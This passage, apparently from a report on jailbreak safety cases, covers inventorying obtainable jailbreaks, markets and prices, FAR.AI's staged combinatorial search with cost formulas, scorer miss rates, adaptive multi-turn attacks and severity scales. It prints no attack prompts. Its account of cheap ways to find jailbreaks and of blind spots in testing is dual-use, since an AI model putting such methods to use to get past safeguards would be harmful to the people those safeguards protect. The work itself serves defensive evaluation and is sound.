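Finished attacks still need their own entries because some still work. FAR.AI's testers broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak they had not changed. 0DIN, a business that catalogues jailbreaks and sells the details to customers, tested its catalogue on successive Anthropic models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing.

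A month later, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both results can be right, since 0DIN's jailbreaks may not be universal and Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards in between.

The inventory should also include published programs that search for a jailbreak against a live model. Timm and colleagues left these programs out of their tests, but anyone can download them, and the price column can include the cost of running them.

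Two people who search separately can estimate how many attacks they have both missed. Suppose one finds 40 attacks, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's attacks, so her 30 are probably about half of everything available, which puts the total at about 60. Together they have 50, so about 10 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both people will tend to find the same easy attacks and both may lack access to closed groups.

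### What to record

Each entry in the inventory needs the date the attack became available, the date the searchers found it, and the date someone last confirmed that it worked. The gap between the first two dates shows how far behind the search is. If searchers typically find an attack three weeks after someone posts it, an inventory dated 1 December is fairly complete only for attacks posted before about 10 November.

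The date of the last confirmation matters because a reported attack may keep working for a long time. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who helped describe several ways around Anthropic's protections in July said in December that one still worked and that the company wasn't answering his emails. This is his account, but a developer could check whether the attack still works by running it again.

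Searchers should record the exact model version an attack targets, along with its settings and any filters around it, because an update can close one weakness and leave others open. They should also record the seller's asking price, what the buyer received, and how many purchases failed, because an advertised price and a completed purchase are very different kinds of evidence.

A public entry can describe an attack without including it. 0DIN's entry *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* gives a case number, a short summary, the models affected and some test scores, but 0DIN reserves the full prompts for paying customers. A safety case could likewise give general readers a summary and the regulator the full text. But if any stranger could buy a 0DIN subscription for less than the attacker's budget, the full prompts would count as obtainable too.

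### Who should keep the inventory

The developer knows its own safeguards best and receives many of the reports, but it has reasons to keep a poor record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing for AI Frontiers, cite a warning from legal scholars that a company's written record of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Reports can also go unanswered. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. According to Futurism, two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, told the Guardian that some developers never answered their report of a universal jailbreak and that others considered it outside the scope of their bounty programmes.

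Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish, and the clearinghouse would release statistics on how long fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center's process. It depends on developers choosing to take part.

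A clearinghouse seems the best place to keep a master inventory, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. But it would receive only what people chose to report, so someone would still have to search the forums and markets. The inventory would also be very valuable to thieves, which is a good reason to store the prompts separately from the index.

### Buying attacks

Clymer and colleagues would let the red team buy jailbreaks, partly because reading a forum doesn't show what is for sale. They reason that the team should be able to learn of an attack as quickly and easily as a misuser could. The developer would also buy jailbreaks once a novice could afford them.

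The red team buys attacks mainly for information, and a few failed purchases are only weak evidence that working ones aren't for sale. Suppose the team buys ten advertised jailbreaks at $1,000 each and none works. Even if 26% of the offers on the market were genuine, all ten purchases would fail about 5% of the time. After spending $10,000, the developer still couldn't rule out that a novice could get a working jailbreak for about $4,000 on average.

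The developer's purchases are meant to reduce risk, but they put money into the market and may encourage more people to search for jailbreaks. They may also be illegal in some places. Waiting for the price to fall below one novice's budget could be too late, since several novices could pool their money. A developer that already knows how an attack works gains little from buying another copy and would do better to spend the money on a fix.

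Lawful rewards compete with the black market only for people willing to accept the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI and Anthropic both require a non-disclosure agreement for their programmes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also cite Anthropic's warning that someone without a well-paid legitimate channel may have an incentive to sell on a black market. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and allows publication once the timing is settled, but it pays nothing.

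### What an attack costs

Evidence on what jailbreaks actually sell for is very thin. Most of the published figures come from defenders, and they measure other things:

- Anthropic's reward for universal jailbreaks was an offer from a company with its own reasons to pay, and finders had to meet its conditions.
- OpenAI's $500,000 challenge, which Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) describes, asked researchers around the world for new risks in its open-weight gpt-oss models, so it puts no price on a single jailbreak.
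- The $58 and $278 that Timm and colleagues estimated are search costs, and they warn against reading them as absolute prices.

The cost of finding an attack limits what a seller can charge, at least when the buyer could hire an expert instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. At an assumed $500 an hour, that is $3,000 of labour. A novice who couldn't find a willing expert might pay much more, while a seller with fifty customers could recover the cost by charging each of them $60. Because prices could vary this widely, a safety case that depends on the difference between a $2,000 jailbreak and a $5,000 one has very little support.

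There is better evidence that people sell access to models. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

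Resold access and jailbreaks solve different problems for an attacker, so they need separate entries. A resold account makes bans less effective, because the buyer can replace a banned account without passing an identity check, but it doesn't make a model answer harmful requests. An account that the developer has exempted from some safeguards is more useful to an attacker. For example, OpenAI allows sensitive cybersecurity requests from vetted users, so someone who bought a vetted user's account might not need a jailbreak.

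### Why the visible frontier understates the real one

Government testers have repeatedly found attacks that a search of public sources would have missed. The institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026. About two months later, Timm and colleagues tested the same model with mostly public techniques and found no universal jailbreak, though OpenAI may have improved the safeguards in the meantime. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and took measures against them before releasing the model.

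The institute's team is highly skilled and, according to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, has broken every frontier model it has tested, though with growing effort. Its results therefore show that hidden attacks exist, but they are weaker evidence of how many criminals have one.

Known attacks can be hard to discover for several reasons. Non-disclosure agreements can bar people who find an attack from disclosing it indefinitely, even after it has been fixed. Some groups teach jailbreaking privately, as Boko Haram reportedly does with its members. Sellers also have a strong reason to advertise a jailbreak vaguely if it stops working once it becomes public.

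### Saving jailbreaks for stronger models

Attackers may also hold back their best jailbreaks until there is an AI model worth using them on. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes this argument with a simple model. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for defenders to discover and patch, and a future AI model will be more useful to a criminal than today's. An attacker must weigh the chance that the jailbreak stops working against the gain from a more capable AI model.

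Let *H* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months in which its chance of still working falls by half. Let *d* be the number of months it takes AI capabilities to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one more unit of value for the attacker, so a jailbreak that is worth $100 now would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of using it after *m* months, compared with using it today, is

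U(*m*) = 2^(−*m*/*H*) × (1 + *m*/*d*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

*m* = *H*/ln 2 − *d*

If the answer is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay sets *d* at 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling. With that value, waiting helps the attacker only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

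| Half-life | Best wait | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

The argument therefore depends largely on how long jailbreaks last, and 0DIN's catalogue gives a rough indication. The number of its jailbreaks that worked fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 11 on Fable 5, or about three and a half halvings. The half-life could be over three months only if the two models came out more than ten months apart, which is very unlikely because Anthropic released Opus 4 only in May 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026. On these figures, attackers should use their jailbreaks at once.

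But 0DIN's catalogue consists of jailbreaks that a security company already knew about, and a secret one should last longer. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator said that to his knowledge nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would fix one that seemed to have stopped working. The interview is about much older models, however, and he was describing his own work.

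The essay also compares jailbreaks to secret software flaws, which have an estimated median life of about five years. With a half-life that long, the attacker's best wait under the formula is nearly seven years. Hardly anyone planning a crime would wait that long, which suggests the formula should account for attackers needing money, losing interest and getting arrested. If the chance that an attacker is still active also halves every 12 months, a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life has an effective half-life of 6 months, and the best wait drops from 13 months to 4.4.

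An attacker can also use a jailbreak on a few requests and keep it for later, whereas the formula allows only one use. Sparing use seems more likely than complete restraint. The essay's claim that well-funded groups are probably stockpiling jailbreaks is a guess, with no direct evidence given. Stockpiling is plausible for a patient organisation with an attack that works across several generations of models, but much less so for the lone novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, who would have trouble getting such an attack.

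### The jailbreak Pliny said he was withholding

In July 2026, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not release it. Before then, he had usually published his jailbreaks. For example, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and offered money for reports of new risks, he posted his jailbreak publicly.

He gave model bans as a reason, which events the month before help to explain. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release in June and posted screenshots, but Anthropic disputed the claim. The US government then restricted the model. 0DIN names Pliny's jailbreak as the immediate cause, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave refer to an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak. That doesn't sound like Pliny's attack, which he said also covered chemistry and explosives. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions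 Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the restrictions ended on 30 June. Whichever jailbreak was responsible, anyone who published another in July could reasonably have feared that people would lose access to a model again.

Nobody appears to have independently confirmed his claimed July jailbreak. His record makes it credible that he had some kind of attack, but the dispute over Fable 5 shows that he and a developer can disagree about what counts as a break. Screenshots of a few answers also can't show that an attack works on most requests in a domain.

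His stated reason was also different. He was worried about what would follow publication, while the essay's attacker is waiting for a better model. Either reason leaves the same gap in the inventory, and government action against models with public jailbreaks could widen it by discouraging people from publishing.

A controlled test could settle a jailbreaker's claim to have a working attack without spreading the method. A trusted third party would choose requests the jailbreaker hadn't seen, watch him try them on the model, and report how many the model answered. The requests could be milder than real misuse requests, as long as the model's safeguards normally blocked them. The developer would learn whether the attack worked, but would still need its details to block it.

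### A sample entry and a rule for hidden attacks

The table shows two invented entries for the newspaper's crossword assistant, one for an attack that anyone can copy and one for an attack that its finder has announced but kept private.

| Field | Entry 14 | Entry 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Finished jailbreak | Claimed universal jailbreak |
| Source | Public puzzle forum | Finder's post on social media |
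| Became available | 3 November 2026 | Not available |
| Found by searchers | 9 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Last confirmed working | 30 November 2026 | Never independently tested |
| Target | Assistant version 3.2, all filters on | Finder says version 3.2 |
| Price | Free | None offered |
| Evidence for price | Searcher downloaded it | None |
| Skill needed | Copy and paste | Unknown |
| Full text | Restricted file, regulator may see it | Held by finder |
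| Status | Obtainable | Hidden, unconfirmed |

Entry 14 belongs in A(*t*, 0), the free tier. Entry 15 belongs in no obtainable tier, but the newspaper shouldn't ignore it. A workable rule for hidden attacks would depend on how much the developer knows:

- If the developer has the details, it should fix the weakness and test variations of the attack.
- If a trusted third party has confirmed the attack but the developer lacks the details, the developer should assume that publication could come on any day, and show that it could respond before risk exceeded the threshold.
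- If nobody has confirmed the attack, the developer should record the claim, ask for a controlled test, and include the chance that the claim is true in its estimate of private risk.

A hidden attack moves to the obtainable list once a stranger could get a working copy within the budget. Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks includes a discoverability score, which could help a developer decide which hidden attacks to deal with first.

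Even an unconfirmed claim of a jailbreak can change the result of a safety case. In the earlier invented example, the model added 0.43 successful attempts a year with its safeguards working and 4.7 with a universal jailbreak in circulation. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a claimed universal jailbreak is real, and a 10% chance that a real one would leak and stay usable all year. The chance of a usable jailbreak circulating all year is then 5%, which raises the expected number of added successful attempts to about 0.64 a year. If the threshold were 0.5, the model would now exceed it, even though the list of obtainable attacks had not changed.

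## Testing a model against obtainable attacks and reporting the result

After listing the obtainable attacks, a developer has to test whether any of them work on its own model. The finished jailbreaks are simple to run because the list is limited and each one is ready to use. Public techniques are harder to cover because people can combine them in more ways than anyone could test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0 (Timm and colleagues, July 2026) is the fullest worked example of testing a sample of these combinations.

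A model meets this minimum standard if its safeguards stop every known or easily found combination of the listed techniques from reliably getting usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Developers can meet it using only defences that others have already described publicly and put into use, so Timm and colleagues conclude that a model that fails is behind the state of the art.

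### How FAR.AI runs the test

Timm and colleagues tested the 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations of techniques described earlier, out of more than 100 million possible. They spread both groups evenly across the 23 techniques that can carry a harmful request by themselves, so that no single kind of attack dominated.

Each combination had to work on many different requests. The full set has 360, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are for specific technical information with few legitimate uses, and the rest are less technical but openly state a harmful aim. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous work overlaps more with ordinary industry.

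Timm and colleagues also gave each model every request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. So when a combination succeeds on most of a domain's requests, the jailbreak is almost certainly the reason.

Running every combination on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations. The testers used a three-stage filter instead, which they applied separately to each model and domain:

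1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and keep it if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, and keep it if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and count it as a universal jailbreak if at least 54 (75%) succeed.

The first stage takes 240,000 conversations, a ninth of the full number, and only the survivors need any more.

An AI model scores each answer on how fully it complies, how relevant it is, and how many harmful details from a prepared checklist it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it scores high enough on all three. The scorer doesn't check whether the details are correct, so a jailbreak that counts as universal in this test could still produce some wrong answers.

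### What a jailbreak costs to find

The costs given earlier, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are averages. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which was 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. For cyberattacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok 4.5.

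An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and gains little from finding ten versions of the same idea. Appendix B of the FAR.AI report therefore estimates the cost of finding the first one. It imagines an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order, screens each on 8 requests, and runs a longer test of 103 requests on any that succeed at least half the time. The 103 requests are enough to be fairly sure that a jailbreak works on at least 75% of a domain. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

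cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × *N* × *d*

- *c* is the average price of one attempt.
- *s* is the share of combinations that pass the screen.
- *N* is the average number of combinations the attacker goes through before one passes the longer test.
- *d* corrects for duplication. It equals 1 if the working combinations are all different, and rises if they are variations on one idea.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 passes the longer test, and *d* is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average, so the expected cost is 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $175. An attacker who skipped the screen and made all 103 attempts on every combination would pay $1,030 on average.

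With the real data, the formula gives a cost of $102 to $206 to break Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak in either model. The ranking of the models is better supported than the dollar amounts, which depend heavily on the settings. Changing only the screen moved Grok 4.5's typical cost between $120 and $925, but Grok 4.5 stayed the cheapest model to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest.

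All these costs are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, which someone who can copy or buy an attack for a few hundred dollars may not have. Without them, that person would have to build similar tools, perhaps with a coding agent's help, or do the work by hand, so $58 could be far too low. The figure would be much more realistic if someone published a similar toolkit, so a developer should check its inventory for one before using costs like these.

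### The $14,200 lower bound

When the random search finds no successes, *N* and the cost are both infinite. Timm and colleagues then calculate as if the search had been expected to find three, because if it had been expected to find more, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. With 1,000 combinations, that is one success in about 333, which gives a cost of more than $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak.

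They interpret this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong, because the formula estimates an average cost. If one combination in 333 worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100.

The $14,200 bound may also be too high, because Timm and colleagues give the same amount for an attacker who screens combinations and for one who runs the longer test on all of them. Screening cut the cost by a factor of about five to eleven on the two weaker models, and it should save even more when almost nothing passes the screen. Scaling the bound from 103 attempts per combination to 8 would give about $1,100.

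Both bounds apply only to an attacker who searches at random with this toolkit. The random search found no successful attack on GPT-5.5, for instance, but experts at the AI Security Institute broke it in six hours.

### What no successes in 1,000 trials shows

If a share *p* of random combinations works, the chance that 1,000 draws all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. A tester who sees no successes in 1,000 draws can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

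Out of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000. The true number of working combinations might be zero, but a tester couldn't tell zero from 300,000 from this test, and one would be enough if somebody posted it. To be 95% confident from sampling alone that none of the 100 million works, a tester would have to run about 95 million of them.

The figure of 300,000 depends on the assumptions that every combination had the same chance of selection, that the draws were independent, and that the model didn't change during the test. The first assumption isn't quite true because the testers spread their sample evenly across 23 techniques, so the 0.3% strictly applies to further combinations drawn in the same way. The bound doesn't cover the expert's 500 combinations, because they were not a random sample.

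The calculation also assumes that the scorer detects every success. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers. A combination that works on 95% of requests would therefore score about 73% (0.95 × 0.764) and would usually fall just short of the 75% bar.

The table extends this calculation, assuming that the scorer has a 23.6% chance of missing each harmful answer, independently of the others, and ignoring the few false alarms.

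| True share of requests answered | Expected score | Chance of 54 or more successes out of 72 | Chance of 4 or more successes out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 67% | 98% |
| 95% | 73% | 38% | 96% |
| 85% | 65% | 5% | 89% |
| 75% | 57% | 0.2% | 78% |

The final stage would miss most of the jailbreaks that meet the standard's definition of universal. The first stage would catch nearly all of them, because it requires only half of the requests to succeed. If none of 1,000 random combinations passed the final stage, up to 0.8% of combinations could still work on 95% of requests, and a much larger share could work on 85%. If none passed even the first stage, the upper bound would be under 0.4% for every kind of universal jailbreak in the table. A developer should therefore report how many combinations passed each stage.

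The miss rate is uncertain. All 246 true jailbreaks used to measure it came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The validation set also included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none turned out to be a jailbreak, so the scorer's miss rate on well-defended models is unknown. The misses may also not be independent, because some jailbreaks probably produce answers in a form that the scorer nearly always recognises, and others in a form that it often misses.

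This matters most in biology, where the scorer missed 33% of the true jailbreaks, though with only 60 examples the real rate could be anywhere from 23% to 46%. At 33%, a jailbreak that got every biology request answered would score 67% on average and clear the bar only about 8% of the time, so the lack of universal biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks. But that lack probably isn't just a scoring error. Filters blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 and nearly all of those to Gemini 3.1 Pro before the model saw them, but few or none of the explosives requests.

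### Adaptive attacks

Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks, which send the same messages whatever the model replies. They left out adaptive attacks, which use each reply to choose the next attempt. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI acknowledges that the test is therefore deliberately not the hardest possible.

Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Leaving out adaptive attacks therefore matters most when testing the models that did best against static ones.

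*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) examined defences that had let through fewer than 10% of automated single-message attacks, and found that people who attacked over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time. The models were much weaker than today's, but the pattern has persisted. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang of the networking company Cisco ran single-message and multi-message tests on the same closed models. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a developer can't estimate a model's resistance to persistent attackers by adding a fixed margin to its single-message result.

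Two results from 2026 contrast with the clean results in FAR.AI's test. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran in spring 2026. The office got a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid from each of the four platforms in under 12 hours.

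Neither result contradicts Timm and colleagues, because a single plan or a few answered questions is a much lower threshold than 54 answers out of 72, and the office tested the platforms some months earlier. But a bomber may need only one plan, and a safety case that counts only universal jailbreaks would leave that attacker out. The developer should therefore set the threshold for each kind of harm according to how many answers it requires.

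A leading developer may learn very little from testing its model on collections of attacks developed against weak models. NIST analysed a red-teaming competition and found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way around.

A developer also has to test the model against the published search programs that fit the attacker's budget. To limit the cost, the developer could start each program only from the few static combinations that came closest to working.

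One failed search is weak evidence, since the program might succeed on the next run. If ten runs all fail, the program could still have up to a 26% chance of success per run, at 95% confidence. Getting that down to 5% takes 59 failed runs, which would cost $295,000 at $5,000 each. A leading developer could probably afford this. Developers also need expert testers, who can find attacks that no published program would. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, the time the AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, but it broke all of them.

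### Averages and the best attack

A test that includes the right attacks can still understate the risk if it reports an average. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium. They used 264 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. They sent each prompt unchanged, then rewrote it with known jailbreaks, all static and limited to a single message. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, averaged over 11 attacks. The increase was much larger for some of the requests that models normally refuse most reliably, such as those about weapons of mass harm, where the share rose from 3.65% to 17.85%.

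Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. One was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*. The two studies used different prompts and attacks, and the benchmark's attack set is secret, so it may not include the attacks that worked for FAR.AI. But averaging across attacks could produce this discrepancy by itself. If ten attacks never work and an eleventh always does, the average success rate is 9%, which is lower than the 11% for plain requests, even though anyone with the eleventh attack can get every answer.

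A safety case should report the success rate of the best attack, with the average as background at most, because people in the adversary class can try all the attacks they can get and keep the one that works. An average over attacks describes someone who picks one at random and never tries another. Maple and colleagues don't publish results for individual attacks on individual models, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because they consider their scoring too unreliable for that level of detail.

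The scorer used by Maple and colleagues judged 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe to be safe, and 37.9% of those labelled safe to be unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the scorer would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe even if every model were perfectly safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. The responses that people labelled must have been harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. Their main contribution for a safety case is the method of testing the same request with and without an attack, which shows how much of the failure the attack causes.

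### Results for current models

FAR.AI's July results are already out of date for the newest models. A clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol is not evidence about a successor with different training and filters. FAR.AI plans to add models to its leaderboard as developers release them.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests. Two of the tracker's benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt, made in one message or several, gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

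| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one biological weapons answer after 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, and after 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. In practice attempts aren't independent, so someone who repeats a failed method will do worse than this, and someone with a method that works will do far better. The rates also don't show whether any single method works on most requests, so nobody can use them to count universal jailbreaks.

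Gray Swan also runs contests in which people attack models live and can adapt as they go. The latest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, and 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages led to a break. The rate was 0.3% for the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the easiest. These averages don't show that only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants made all the breaks, though some of the others may have sent only a few messages.

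### Writing the claim

A report of a test result should give the date and describe exactly what was tested. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, and attributes this to developers modifying the models' safeguards. The same model can also have different safeguards for different customers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends a separate report for each major way of offering the model.

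The test should match what an attacker would face. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced Artificial Analysis' safety index on 1 December. For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service and runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate safety filters, as an attacker could. The index also measures how often models answer harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score.

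The claim should state the budget and name the kinds of attack the developer left out, because readers will otherwise assume that the result covers them. It should also give the statistical bound for any attacks that the developer only sampled. Suppose a developer's model resists every finished jailbreak on the inventory, ten runs of a public search program fail, and no random combination passes even the first stage of the filter. With invented numbers, the claim could read:

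"From 1 to 5 December 2026, we tested version 3.2 with all filters on. It withstood the 40 finished jailbreaks we could copy or buy for $5,000 or less, ten $5,000 runs of a public search program, and 1,000 random combinations of 67 public techniques. Based on the random combinations, we are 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of combinations drawn the same way are universal jailbreaks. We did not test private attacks or adaptive attacks costing more than $5,000."

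## Judging what a newly found attack changes

A claim dated 5 December may be false by 6 December if somebody posts a new jailbreak. The claim fails only if people in the adversary class can obtain the attack and it pushes expected harm over the threshold, so the developer has to check both. If they can obtain the attack but it adds little harm, the developer records it in the inventory and changes nothing else. If the attack is dangerous but its finder keeps it private, the claim stands, but the developer should raise its separate estimate of the risk from private attacks.

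A jailbreak that works on only some requests can still defeat a claim if the estimated risk was already close to the threshold. In the earlier invented example, evading the safeguards for 60 requests took 20 weeks, and the model added 0.43 successful attempts a year. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, every request takes the same effort, and someone posts a jailbreak that works on 15 of the 60. Evasion then takes 15 weeks, the whole project takes 45, and the added risk doubles to about 0.86. Even a jailbreak that worked on only four requests would raise the added risk to 0.52 and defeat the claim. If the threshold were 1, the claim would still hold after the 15-request jailbreak.

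Few developers could redo that calculation for every report, so they need a quicker way to sort serious attacks from trivial ones.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale in July 2026. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

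- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
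- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or public it is. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out the few good answers is still supplying the expertise.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The last reason matters for a claim about obtainable attacks, because the claim has to cover combinations as well as single attacks.

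Adding the scores is consistent with the earlier formula for risk, which multiplied its terms, if each extra point multiplies risk by a constant. This fits a scale with exponential levels. But the total doesn't show whether attackers can obtain an attack, which a safety case needs to establish. For example, if every axis runs from 0 to 4, a private jailbreak that scores 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a public one that scores 1, 1, 2 and 4 both total 8, but only the public one is in the set of obtainable attacks. A developer should therefore record all four scores and not just the level.

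### The two axes that measure access and skill

The last two axes correspond closely to the two parts of copying an attack. Discoverability covers obtaining it, and ease of weaponization covers applying it, since Anthropic scores the latter from the point where the attacker already has the recipe. This axis measures skill with language models, whereas the capability axis measures whether the output helps cyber experts or only novices. The scale thus separates two kinds of skill that definitions of a "novice" tend to merge.

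The highest and lowest discoverability scores can both apply to the same technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or almost as easy to find as if it were. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A simple trick that one researcher has reported privately therefore qualifies for both scores. Confidentiality shows only that this researcher won't spread the trick, and somebody else might find it the same day. The score should reflect whichever is easier, finding the attack or getting a copy. For a safety case, the score also needs a date and a price for obtaining the attack.

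*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a rival proposal from CNAS, a national security research centre in Washington, handles access in more detail. It would grade jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth is whether the jailbreak lasts for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Its levels run from a single sophisticated team to groups that share methods, and then to public release, with separate levels for a published technique and a published prompt. Separating these two is useful because attackers who share only a method do not become equally good at using it, as the experiments with AI attackers showed.

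### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic's capability axis compares a jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the assessment. Log4Shell, the example in Anthropic's draft, shows how much the date matters. It was a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in Log4j, logging software built into a huge number of other programs.

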